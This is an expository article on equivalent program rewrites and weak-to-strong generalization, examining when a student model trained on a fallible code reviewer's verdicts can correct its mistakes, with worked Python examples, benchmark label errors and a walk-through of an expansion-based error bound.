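# Equivalent rewritings of a program and the correction of a weak reviewer's mistakes about code correctness

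## Weak reviewers, wrong labels and rewritten programs

An equivalent rewriting of a program changes its text but not its behaviour. For example, a programmer might rename a variable or replace one kind of loop with an equivalent one. The behaviour stays the same, so the new program is correct if the old one was, and otherwise has the same bug. But people and AI models who read code sometimes overlook bugs, and whether they overlook a particular bug may depend on how the code is written.

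This possibility bears on a branch of machine learning in which a strong model learns from the judgements, some of them wrong, of a weaker model or a less capable person. The strong model sometimes becomes more accurate than the judge it learned from, and one theory attributes this to wrongly judged examples that have many rightly judged ones close by. Equivalent programs are natural candidates for such neighbours, but their usefulness depends on whether a reviewer who overlooks a subtle bug in one version of a program catches it in another.

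### Correctness and the reviewer's two mistakes

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which states what the program must do. A function that sorts a list of people by name is correct if the task was to sort by name but incorrect if it was to sort by age. Each pair of a program and a specification has a correctness label, which is the true answer, "correct" or "incorrect".

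A reviewer reads the pair and gives a verdict, which can be wrong in two ways. In a false acceptance, the reviewer calls an incorrect program correct, and a bug goes into use. In a false rejection, the reviewer calls a correct program incorrect, and the author wastes time looking for a fault that does not exist.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models as reviewers. Each model received a plain-English task description and a Java or Python function, and had to decide whether the function did what the description asked. Each model judged 2,686 functions, some written by human programmers and some by the models themselves. The researchers ran tests on every function to get the true label. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge of the eight, but it still accepted half of the wrong functions. It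 is now several generations old, so this figure can't be applied to current models, but it gives an idea of how often a weak reviewer can accept wrong code.

Even the "true" labels needed checking. Crupi and colleagues discarded 86 of the benchmark's 460 programming problems before they began. In 59 of these, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. In the other 27, the tests passed a function that did nothing or only returned a dummy value such as zero. Tests can misrepresent the specification, and most code in ordinary use has no complete set of them.

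### How a student can outgrow its supervisor

The study of weak supervisors and strong learners took its present form at OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. One of their examples was an assistant that writes a million lines of code so complicated that nobody could reliably tell whether it followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. Because no such assistant existed, they studied an analogy in which a small language model took the human's place as supervisor.

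They began by fine-tuning the small model, that is, training it further, on the true answers to some task. This gave them the weak supervisor. The supervisor then answered a fresh set of questions, with mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model on those answers alone. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on true answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

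PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 80% when trained on true answers, and the student reaches 70%, then the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost nothing recovered under the weakest supervisors. On the task closest to real supervision, predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues substantially improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers,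 even against the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

It is surprising that this works, since the student is trained to match the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake. Burns and colleagues favoured the explanation that the large model has already learned most of the relevant knowledge from its original training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. They also found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and early experiments suggested that students do better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate.

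The weak reviewer is the person or model whose fallible verdicts on whether code is correct serve as training labels. A pseudolabel is one of these verdicts, used in place of the true correctness label. The student is the stronger model that trains on the pseudolabels. Pseudolabel correction occurs when the student ends up more accurate than the pseudolabels were.

Later results are encouraging on small models but weak on large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent better training methods. On chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent a week tuning known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap; the agents reached 0.97 in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The team also tested two methods from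 chat preferences on judging whether code is correct, and one worked while the other failed. The one that failed relied heavily on the student's own judgements before any training, which were weaker on code than on the other tasks, and much weaker than on mathematics.

Theorists disagree about the mechanism. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, or trains under stronger constraints, or stops training before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked instead at how the examples relate to one another. Their theorem assumes a condition called expansion, which roughly means that badly labelled examples have many well-labelled neighbours. If the student tends to give neighbours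 the same answer, it cannot reproduce a wrong label without also getting many of the neighbours wrong. One of their examples of a neighbour in ordinary text is a fluent paraphrase. The closest equivalent in code is a rewritten program that behaves the same way, and there the meaning can, in principle, be preserved exactly.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026 and asked subsets of them what had changed. Of those asked about keeping up with reviews, 56% found it harder than before AI-assisted coding and 22% found it easier. Of those asked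 about subtly incorrect code, 40% said they saw it more often and 26% less often. These are impressions, not counts of bugs, but they suggest that the verdicts available for training a model come from reviewers who are short of time.

### One function, four versions

Suppose a small Python function has to meet specification A: given a list of whole-number temperature readings and a limit, return how many readings are above the limit and how many are not.

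Version 1:

```python
def count(readings, limit):
    high = 0
    low = 0
    for i in range(1, len(readings)):
        if readings[i] > limit:
            high = high + 1
        else:
            low = low + 1
    return high, low
```

Version 2, with renamed variables and swapped if/else branches:

```python
def count(readings, limit):
    x = 0
    y = 0
    for k in range(1, len(readings)):
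        if readings[k] <= limit:
            y = y + 1
        else:
            x = x + 1
    return x, y
```

Version 3, with a while-loop in place of the for-loop:

```python
def count(readings, limit):
    high = 0
    low = 0
    i = 1
    while i < len(readings):
        if readings[i] > limit:
            high = high + 1
        else:
            low = low + 1
        i = i + 1
    return high, low
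```

Version 4, with the first two statements in the other order:

```python
def count(readings, limit):
    low = 0
    high = 0
    for i in range(1, len(readings)):
        if readings[i] > limit:
            high = high + 1
        else:
            low = low + 1
    return high, low
```

All four versions contain the same bug. Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, and the loop starts at 1, so it skips the first reading. For the readings 90, 70 and 95 and a limit of 80, the right answer is two high and one low, but every version returns one high and one low.

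A change of this kind is a semantics-preserving transformation: it alters the text of a program and leaves its behaviour the same in every respect that the specification mentions. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, used six of them on Java code, and their list is a fair sample of the basic repertoire:

- rename a variable
- swap two neighbouring statements, provided neither depends on the other
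- insert a statement that has no effect, such as an unused piece of text
- turn a for-loop into a while-loop, or the reverse
- replace a switch statement, which chooses among several cases, with a chain of ifs
- flip a true/false variable and adjust every place that uses it

The branch swap in version 2 also requires the programmer to reverse the condition, so that "above the limit" becomes "at or below the limit". Each transformation has side conditions like this, and a careless rewrite can change what a program does.

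The variant family of a program is the set of all programs reachable from it by a stated set of semantics-preserving transformations. Families grow quickly. Making or omitting each of the four changes above independently already gives sixteen programs for a single choice of new names. All members behave alike, so they share one correctness label, but their pseudolabels may differ. Rabin and colleagues give an example with code2vec, a neural network that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. The network correctly predicted "compareTo" for a method that compares two objects, but it predicted "getCount" after the researchers changed one variable's name from "other" to "var0".

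### A bug missed once and a bug missed everywhere

Suppose a weak reviewer checks the four versions against specification A on separate occasions. In version 1, the reviewer skims over `range(1, len(readings))` because it looks familiar, and judges the program correct. In version 3, the starting position is on its own line, `i = 1`. The reviewer asks why the count does not begin at 0 and finds the bug.

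Under specification C, the same code must skip the first entry in the list, which is a calibration value, and count a reading exactly at the limit as high. The loop is now correct, but the comparison is wrong because it counts a reading of 80 as low when the limit is 80. If the reviewer misremembers the rule and believes that only readings above the limit count as high, renaming or changing the loop will not help, because the reviewer already understands what each version does.

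| Specification | True label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: count every reading; high means above the limit | incorrect | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| C: skip the first entry; high means at or above the limit | incorrect | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The first row is a mixed family, where the weak reviewer judges some members correctly and others incorrectly. The second is a uniformly misjudged family, where it misjudges every member.

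The two families affect a student trained on these verdicts very differently. The pseudolabels in the mixed family contradict one another, so a student that tends to treat the four programs alike cannot fit them all, and this can lead it to depart from the reviewer. In the uniformly misjudged family, the student can fit all four wrong labels without contradiction, and sixteen or a thousand more variants would only repeat the mistake. Any correction would have to come from outside the family, either from other programs on which the reviewer applied the rule or from the student's prior knowledge.

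A mixed family does not guarantee correction either. The separate line in version 3 attracts attention whether or not anything is wrong with it. If the specification had been to skip the calibration value and count readings above the limit, all four versions would have been correct, and a reviewer suspicious of `i = 1` might have rejected version 3 by mistake. Correction also depends on the proportion of wrong verdicts. Three of the four verdicts in the first row are wrong, so a student that followed the majority would get the wrong answer.

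## When a rewrite keeps the correctness label exactly

The four versions of the temperature function share a correctness label because they behave alike, and a definition of "alike" turns this observation into a small theorem. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, define equivalence relative to choices that somebody must make before comparing two programs: which inputs count, which effects count as behaviour, what to assume about files, clocks and libraries, and how to treat runs that do not stop. Let D be the set of inputs, and let B_P(x) stand for everything observable when program P runs on input x. Then

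P and Q are equivalent if B_P(x) = B_Q(x) for every x in D.

A program's observable behaviour covers its returned value, errors, changes to files or to data that the caller can see, and whether it stops. Comparing only returned values can miss differences in behaviour. Kachroo and colleagues compared two repairs of the same fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both repaired functions returned nothing, but one cleared a whole cache and the other cleared only the cache's default part.

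The theorem requires a specification that concerns only behaviour. Such a specification can be written as a set S of permitted pairs of input and behaviour, and P is correct when (x, B_P(x)) is in S for every x in D. If P and Q are equivalent, B_P(x) = B_Q(x) for every x in D, so Q is correct exactly when P is.

Programmers who compare an old version of a function with a new one often settle for less than full equivalence. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) sets out two weaker relations. Partial equivalence requires the versions to agree only on inputs where the old version stops. Conditional equivalence requires agreement only where the old version already had some property worth keeping, which leaves room for a bug fix. Under either relation, the new version can be correct even if the old one is incorrect. Suppose the old version is a while-loop that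 starts at `i = 0` and lacks the line `i = i + 1`. It runs forever on every list except the empty one, where it returns two zeros. A correct counting function also returns two zeros there, so it is partially equivalent to the broken one. The label "correct" carries over under partial equivalence, because a correct old version stops on every input and the new version must then agree with it everywhere.

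### Time, secrets, names and rounding

The theorem does not apply when the specification concerns something that B leaves out, most commonly running time. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Vieira, 2023) describes a system that searches for faster programs by applying meaning-preserving rewrites. One example adds up the weights of all paths through a network from a set of starting points to a set of end points. The original program computes a total for every pair of points, which takes time proportional to N³ for N points. The rewritten program keeps one total per point, covering all the paths that reach it from the start, and takes time proportional to N². For ten thousand points, that is roughly a hundred million steps instead of a trillion. Both programs give the same answers, but the rewritten one could meet a time limit in the specification that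 the original fails. Similarly, a rewrite that copies a long list instead of reading it in place could exceed a memory limit that the original meets.

Timing can also reveal secrets. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same answers as one that always compares every character, but an attacker can time it to learn how many characters were right. Compilers, which rewrite every program they translate, can introduce related leaks. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and run ahead, and a wrong prediction leaves traces that an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) examined 393 of the calls that programs use to request services from the Linux kernel. Depending on the settings, a single optimisation in the GCC 9.3.0 compiler introduced potential leaks of this kind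 into between 2 and 20 of these calls without changing the results they return.

Some specifications restrict the program's text itself. If other programs call a function by the name `count`, renaming it breaks them, although renaming a variable inside it does not. Linux has stricter rules for the small extensions that users can load into the kernel, which an automatic checker must first approve. *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (2021) describes K2, which rewrites such extensions to make them faster. Its developers found that the checker could accept one sequence of instructions and reject an equivalent one, for instance because it forbids certain instructions on certain kinds of memory. They added these restrictions to K2 one by one, as they came across rewritten programs that failed to load.

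A program can also inspect its own text, which programmers call reflection. In Python, `locals()` returns the names and values of a function's local variables. If the temperature function ended with `return locals()`, version 1 would return entries called "high" and "low" and version 2 would return "x" and "y", so renaming a variable would change the output.

Swapping statements is risky when several parts of a program run at once. Suppose one part stores a result and then sets a flag to show that it is ready, while another part waits for the flag and then reads the result. The first part's two statements don't depend on each other, so the usual rule allows swapping them. After the swap, the waiting part can find the flag set and read the result before it has been stored. Because the parts can run in different orders, a concurrent program can have several possible behaviours on one input,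 and an equivalence check has to compare all of them.

Regrouping a floating-point sum can also change its result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, because the machine rounds after each addition. Both results are correct under a specification that tolerates small errors. But if the next line checks whether the sum is greater than 0.6, the two versions take different branches and can return different answers.

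### The check that GCC removed

The C language causes a deeper difficulty because its standard does not define what some operations do, such as reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing) or letting a signed integer grow past its largest value. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools that detect such faults, explains that a compiler may assume these operations never happen and optimise the program accordingly.

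In 2009 this led to a security hole in Linux. In simplified form, the code was:

```c
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a value from the structure that `tun` points to, and the next two return an error if `tun` is null. As a commenter explained in Arch Linux's *null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009), the order of the statements was the problem. If `tun` is null, the first line already has undefined behavior, so GCC could assume that `tun` was not null, and it deleted the check as redundant. An attacker could place memory at address zero, so that the read succeeded and the kernel carried on with a pointer it should have rejected. According to the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), local users could gain privileges this way on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 if the kernel was compiled without the option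 that keeps such checks.

Under the C standard, the code with the check and the code without it are interchangeable, because they behave the same on every input for which the standard defines a behaviour. On a real machine, only the version with the check blocked the attack. Moving the check above the read would also look like a harmless reordering, but it would fix the bug.

We can restore the theorem for C either by restricting D to inputs on which the program never reaches an undefined operation, or by choosing one compiler and machine and defining behaviour as whatever the compiled program does there. Restricting D often excludes the inputs that matter for security. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, notes that many entries in a contest for innocent-looking but malicious C programs relied on buffer overflows and array-bounds violations, both of which C leaves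 undefined.

### Why no list of rules is complete

Even with all these choices settled, no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. For any program H, we can build a program Q that runs H and returns 0 if H finishes. Q is equivalent to a program that loops forever exactly when H never finishes. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

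Rewriting tools avoid this problem by applying only rules that somebody has proved safe. Vieira treats the result as a graph, with programs as points and safe rewrites as the lines between them. Two programs joined by a path are equivalent, but programs with no path between them may be equivalent too. Vieira points out that some equivalent programs must be unconnected, even among programs without variables in Dyna, the small language the system uses. Such programs can encode context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings, and no algorithm can decide whether two of these grammars generate the same strings.

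Every set of safe, checkable rules for general programs misses some equivalences, so adding more rules can't close all the gaps. If a machine can check each rewriting step, it can also list every equivalence the rules yield, by working through longer and longer chains of steps over longer and longer programs. If this list contained every true equivalence, one could find out whether H finishes by running H while watching the list for the pair Q and L. If H finishes, the run ends. If H never finishes, Q and L are equivalent, and the pair eventually appears on the list. One would therefore get an answer in either case, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

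A variant family is therefore always smaller than the set of all equivalent programs. It may leave out a version in which a particular reviewer would have spotted the bug at once, because no sequence of the chosen rules produces it.

The side conditions on a rule can be easy to miss. One of Vieira's rewrites, folding, replaces an expression with a name the program has defined as equal to it. If a program defines s as a + b, replacing a + b with s elsewhere is harmless, but replacing it in the definition itself produces "s equals s", which defines nothing. Folding one step too early in the path-counting program has this effect, so Vieira had to work out conditions that rule out such folds.

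Complete sets of rules do exist for restricted languages. In Kleene algebra with tests, which the computer scientist Dexter Kozen developed in the 1990s, a program consists of tests and actions, and the algebra ignores what the actions do. Write bp for "continue only if b holds, then do p", a plus sign for a choice between two courses, a star for repetition any number of times, and ¬b for "not b". The two basic control structures become:

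- if b then p else q = bp + (¬b)q
- while b do p = (bp)*(¬b)

Reversing the test and swapping the branches of the first expression gives (¬b)q + (¬¬b)p. This equals the original expression because the order of a choice does not matter and ¬¬b is the same as b. The branch swap in version 2 is therefore safe for any test and any actions. Kozen and Frederick Smith proved that the algebra's rules yield every equation that holds for all actions, and an algorithm can decide whether a given equation is one of them.

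This completeness comes from ignoring what the actions do. Version 4 of the temperature function swaps `high = 0` and `low = 0`. Justifying the swap in the algebra requires pq = qp, which is false for most pairs of actions, so a person has to add it as an assumption for these two. With enough such assumptions, equivalence can become undecidable again.

### Pairs that only looked equivalent

When there are too few proven rules, people use tests and treat two programs as equivalent if they agree on every input tried. But random tests can easily miss a difference that only a few inputs reveal. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, calculated how many inputs a security repair affects. For one Linux patch, the old and new code differed only when a certain variable was between 8 and 63, which is 56 of about 4.3 billion values. A million random tests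 would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of distinguishing the vulnerable program from the repaired one.

Hand-written tests do better, but they also miss some differences in behavior. Kachroo and colleagues compared 331 AI-written repairs to real software, all of which had passed the projects' tests, with the human-written repairs. In 94 cases (28%), they found an input on which the two repairs behaved differently. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a repair can differ from the human-written one and still do what the task required.

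The same team checked EquiBench, a benchmark of program pairs labeled as equivalent or not. They had a language model look for inputs on which the two programs in a pair might behave differently, then ran both programs on those inputs. They examined 1,200 Python pairs, 600 of which were labeled "equivalent". In 216 of those 600, the two programs behaved differently.

| EquiBench subset | How the programs in an "equivalent" pair relate | Pairs labelled equivalent | Shown to differ |
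|---|---|---|---|
| OJ_V | a program and a copy with renamed variables | 200 | 0 |
| OJ_A | different solutions to the same programming problem | 200 | 111 |
| OJ_VA | different solutions, with variables renamed as well | 200 | 105 |

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) draws the same distinction, likening OJ_V to programs paired with altered copies of themselves and OJ_A to pairs of different programs that do the same job. This contrast is the most useful result here for copying labels from one program to another. Renaming is proven to preserve behavior, and none of the renamed pairs failed, while more than half of the pairs of separate solutions did. The true number of errors may be higher, because the team ran only the pairs that the model had challenged.

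In one of the failed pairs, both programs check a grid for marked cells that have no marked neighbour above, below or beside them. To avoid looking outside the grid, one program moves any position beyond the edge back to the nearest cell. When the only marked cell is in a corner, this program counts the cell as its own neighbour and answers "Yes", while the other correctly answers "No". Anyone who trusted the benchmark and copied the label "correct" across this pair would have labelled a buggy program correct. In another pair, both programs add up the first decimal digits of a fraction, one using exact long division and the other using ordinary computer division, which rounds. For the first sixteen decimals of 10/3, the exact method gives 48 and the rounded one gives 50.

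An older benchmark, EqBench, has similar errors. Sarker and colleagues found five pairs of C programs that it wrongly lists as equivalent, all because of integer overflow. In one pair, multiplying a large positive number by five can give a negative result, so the two programs take different paths. The midpoint calculation in binary search can overflow in a similar way. Charalambous and colleagues found nine wrong labels among the 147 C pairs that EqBench lists as equivalent. Their basic checker reached a verdict on only 70 of the 272 C pairs, equivalent and non-equivalent, and ran out of time or failed on the rest, so more of the 147 labels may be wrong.

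Language models cannot safely replace such checks. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a model that labeled two pieces of code equivalent after assuming from their names that the library functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` were exact opposites.

Mistakes also occur in the other direction, when a change meant to break a program leaves its behaviour the same. Testers often plant small faults in a program to check whether their tests detect them, and they call the altered programs mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants behave exactly like the original. Suppose someone repairs version 3 of the temperature function by starting at `i = 0`, and then plants a fault by replacing `i < len(readings)` with `i != len(readings)`.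 The function behaves as before, because `i` goes up by one at a time and always reaches the length of the list. In the unrepaired version, which starts at 1, the same replacement makes the function crash on an empty list. A training set that marked every mutant "incorrect" would therefore contain wrong labels before any reviewer had looked at it.

### Specifications that accept different behaviour

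A rewrite that is equivalent to the original program keeps its correctness label, but two programs can have the same label without being equivalent. Two incorrect programs can be wrong in different ways, and two correct programs can behave differently if the specification allows more than one output. For example, a route planner that must return a shortest route may return any of the routes tied for shortest.

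In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for at least one valid input. Under a strong specification, all correct programs return the same outputs, so a program is correct exactly when its outputs match those of a known correct one. Under a weak specification, this comparison would reject some correct programs.

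The team worked in Dafny, where programmers write a specification alongside the code and an automatic prover checks that the code meets it. To show that a specification is weak, they altered the code, kept the altered versions that still passed the prover, and looked for an input on which an altered version and the original gave different outputs. One function calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. The team replaced the whole calculation with `result := 0`, and the prover accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

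Of 3,910 functions from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications. The benchmarks' own "weak" or "strong" labels for the specifications were wrong in 16.3% of cases. In the smaller benchmark, where people assigned the labels by hand, 19 of the 20 errors were weak specifications marked as strong.

This widens the choice of neighbours, because under a weak specification a correct program can have correct neighbours that no semantics-preserving transformation would produce. Each of these neighbours needs its own proof against the specification, since its correctness no longer follows from equivalence. If the specification omits a requirement, a program that violates that requirement can still be labelled correct. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request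 exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed verification, so both versions were correct under the written specification.

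## The expansion condition applied to equivalent programs

Two equivalent programs share a correctness label, so a reviewer who gives them different verdicts must be wrong about one of them. Lang and colleagues used such conflicts to bound the student's error. Their theorem allows any definition of "neighbour", and they tested it on film reviews with paraphrases as neighbours. Using equivalent programs instead guarantees that neighbours share a label, but it makes the expansion condition harder to meet.

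### Neighbours, expansion and robustness

Each example is a specification paired with a program. The theorem treats each true label separately. For incorrect programs, the reviewer's mistakes are all false acceptances, so the programs it rejects form the well-labelled set and those it accepts form the badly labelled set. Correct programs need a second calculation, in which the mistakes are false rejections.

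The theorem requires α, the share of examples in the badly labelled set, to be below one half. GPT-4-turbo, which accepted half of the wrong functions in the study by Crupi and colleagues, would just miss this requirement. Lang and colleagues also assume that the same text always gets the same verdict. This assumption fits a language model run without randomness better than it fits a person who gets tired.

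A neighbourhood function gives each example a set of neighbours. It must be symmetric, so if Q is a neighbour of P, then P is a neighbour of Q. The neighbourhood of a set contains every example that has a neighbour in the set.

Expansion compares two sets of examples, A and B. The pair has (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

(share of A that neighbours U) > c × (share of B that lies in U).

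With c = 0.8, for example, a subset containing half of B must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of A. The number q exempts small subsets. The shares reflect how often examples occur in the data, so a variant that nobody writes or generates adds nothing to them.

For pseudolabel correction, B is the well-labelled set and A is the badly labelled set, so the condition requires large groups of well-labelled examples to have many badly labelled neighbours. The usual summary reverses this, with badly labelled examples having many well-labelled neighbours. The two conditions use the same connections but can hold to different degrees.

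The theorem requires expansion only for subsets of B that could be the well-labelled examples on which some possible student is both right and robust. The possible students are all the classifiers that the training method can choose from, which form the hypothesis class.

A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same answer. This is strict, so Lang and colleagues also define a weaker condition, η-robustness, which allows the student's answer to differ on at most a share η of the neighbours. Average-case robustness is weaker still. It concerns the chance γ that the student gives different answers to a random example and a random neighbour of that example. The share of examples at which the student is not η-robust is at most γ/η. If γ is 1% and η is 10%, that is at most 10% of the examples.

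### The bound on the student's error

Suppose the relevant subsets of the well-labelled set expand to the badly labelled set with constants c and q, where q is less than ¾(1 − 2α). Suppose also that the student either disagrees with the pseudolabel or fails to be robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples. Then

err ≤ dis + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × non

where

- err is the share of examples on which the student is wrong
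- dis is the share on which the student disagrees with the reviewer
- α is the share on which the reviewer is wrong
- c is the amount of expansion
- non is the share at which the student is not robust.

The argument is easiest to follow for a fully robust student, for which "non" is zero. Let u be the share of the reviewer's mistakes that the student corrects. These corrections account for αu of the disagreement, so the remaining dis − αu consists of new mistakes on well-labelled examples. The student also keeps α(1 − u) of the old mistakes. Adding the new and old mistakes gives

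err = dis + α − 2αu.

Because disagreement is capped, the student is right on at least three quarters of the well-labelled examples. By expansion, the examples it gets right have neighbours that make up at least ¾c of the badly labelled set. A robust student must give those neighbours the same correct answer. So u is at least ¾c, and substituting this value gives the bound.

With no expansion, c is zero and the bound becomes dis + α. This holds for any student, because a student can be wrong only where the reviewer is wrong or where the two disagree. To guarantee that a fully robust student beats the reviewer, the bound must be below α, which means

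dis < 1.5cα.

For example, suppose a reviewer accepts 200 of 1,000 incorrect programs, so that α is 0.2, and suppose c is 0.8. The limit on disagreement is then 0.24, or 240 programs. If a fully robust student overturns 200 verdicts, at least 120 are corrections and at most 80 are new mistakes. At most 80 old mistakes remain, so the student makes at most 160 errors, compared with the reviewer's 200. If the student overturns 260 verdicts, the bound rises to 220 errors and no longer guarantees an improvement. A fully robust student also can't simply copy the reviewer, because it has to overturn at least 120 verdicts.

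Failures of robustness raise the bound more when the reviewer is less accurate. Their coefficient, 2α/(1 − 2α), is about 0.67 when α is 0.2 but 9 when α is 0.45. Even in the example above, if the student were not robust at 10% of the programs, the bound would rise from 16% to nearly 23%, which is worse than the reviewer's 20%.

The theorem also holds for students that are robust only on average, but it needs a stronger form of expansion. The neighbourhoods must still be large enough after a share η of the connections is removed, with connections weighted by how common the connected examples are. A group of programs that reaches many badly labelled programs only through a few rare variants would not meet this condition.

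### Paraphrased film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews, using a very crude reviewer. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. Only 6% of the reviews received a label. The student was a linear classifier whose input came from SentenceBERT, a language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

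The neighbours of a review were its paraphrases. In one of the paper's examples, a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", so the rule labels it positive. A paraphrase model removes "incredible", and GPT-4 then rewrites the result to include "horrible". The rule labels this final version negative, though its meaning is the same as the original's.

| True label | Expansion (c) | Rule's error (α) | Student's disagreement with the rule | Computed bound on the student's error | Student's error |
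|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive (label 1) | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The computed bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem, but the simple condition leads to the same conclusions. For negative reviews, the disagreement (0.12) is below 1.5cα (0.14), so the theory predicts correction, and the student did make fewer mistakes than the rule. For positive reviews, the disagreement (0.29) is above 1.5cα (0.25), so the theory gives no guarantee, and the student did slightly worse than the rule.

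The match is encouraging, but the experiment was small and the measurements were rough. Finding the subset that expands least is intractable, so the researchers trained five students on different parts of the data and used the lowest expansion they found. They also left the robustness term out of the computed bounds. The errors in the table are meant to be the worst of the five runs. Averaged over the runs, the student was right on 69.1% of the positive reviews, compared with 67.1% for the rule, so the failure on positive reviews is less clear than it looks in the table. For negative reviews, the reported average error is 4.5%, which can't be right if the worst of the same runs was 4%.

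*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the same theory to a network that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The student did better than its pseudolabels, as the theory allows, but the computed error bound of 0.32 was nearly twice the observed error of 0.17.

### Equivalent programs in place of paraphrases

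For programs, the natural neighbours of an example are the other members of its variant family, paired with the same specification. The neighbour relation must be symmetric, but a list of transformations may not include the reverse of each one. If the list allows inserting a statement that has no effect but not deleting one, we can either add the deletion to the list or count two programs as neighbours whenever either can be rewritten into the other.

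When neighbours are exactly equivalent programs, they always share a correctness label, so a student that is always right is also fully robust. Other definitions of "neighbour" do not ensure this. For example, changing `i = 1` to `i = 0` in version 3 of the temperature function fixes the bug with a single-character edit. If programs with similar text counted as neighbours, a robust student would give both programs the same label and be wrong about one of them.

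Earlier work treated label preservation and expansion as separate conditions. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied students that fit pseudolabels while also trying to answer consistently when the input changes slightly. The theorem of Lang and colleagues builds on this work. Wei and colleagues write μ for the share of examples that have an altered version with a different true label. Their version of c measures how much a set of examples grows when its neighbours are added, and it must be greater than 3. The reviewer must also be wrong on fewer than a third of the examples in each class. The best student under their training objective then satisfies

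err ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × (reviewer's error) + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ.

If c is 5 and the reviewer is wrong on 20% of examples, the bound is 10% when μ is zero, which exact equivalence ensures. If 4% of examples have an altered version with the wrong label, the bound rises to 20% and no longer guarantees an improvement over the reviewer.

Other applications have to assume that labels are preserved or enforce this approximately. *DC-W2S* (2026) extends the theory to models that grade individual steps of reasoning in biology. It finds neighbours by comparing numerical representations of the steps, and its proof assumes that neighbours of the relevant steps share a true label. In the film-review experiment, Lang and colleagues used a classifier to discard paraphrases that seemed to change the label, but the classifier was wrong on 10.6% of reviews.

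Label preservation does not produce expansion. Suppose the reviewer gives every program in a family the same label, so that each family is labelled either entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly. Then no correctly labelled program has an incorrectly labelled neighbour, so c is zero and the bound is the trivial dis + α.

In this case, robustness alone cannot prove that a student corrects the reviewer's mistakes. A student that copied every verdict, including the mistakes, would answer consistently within each family and so be fully robust.

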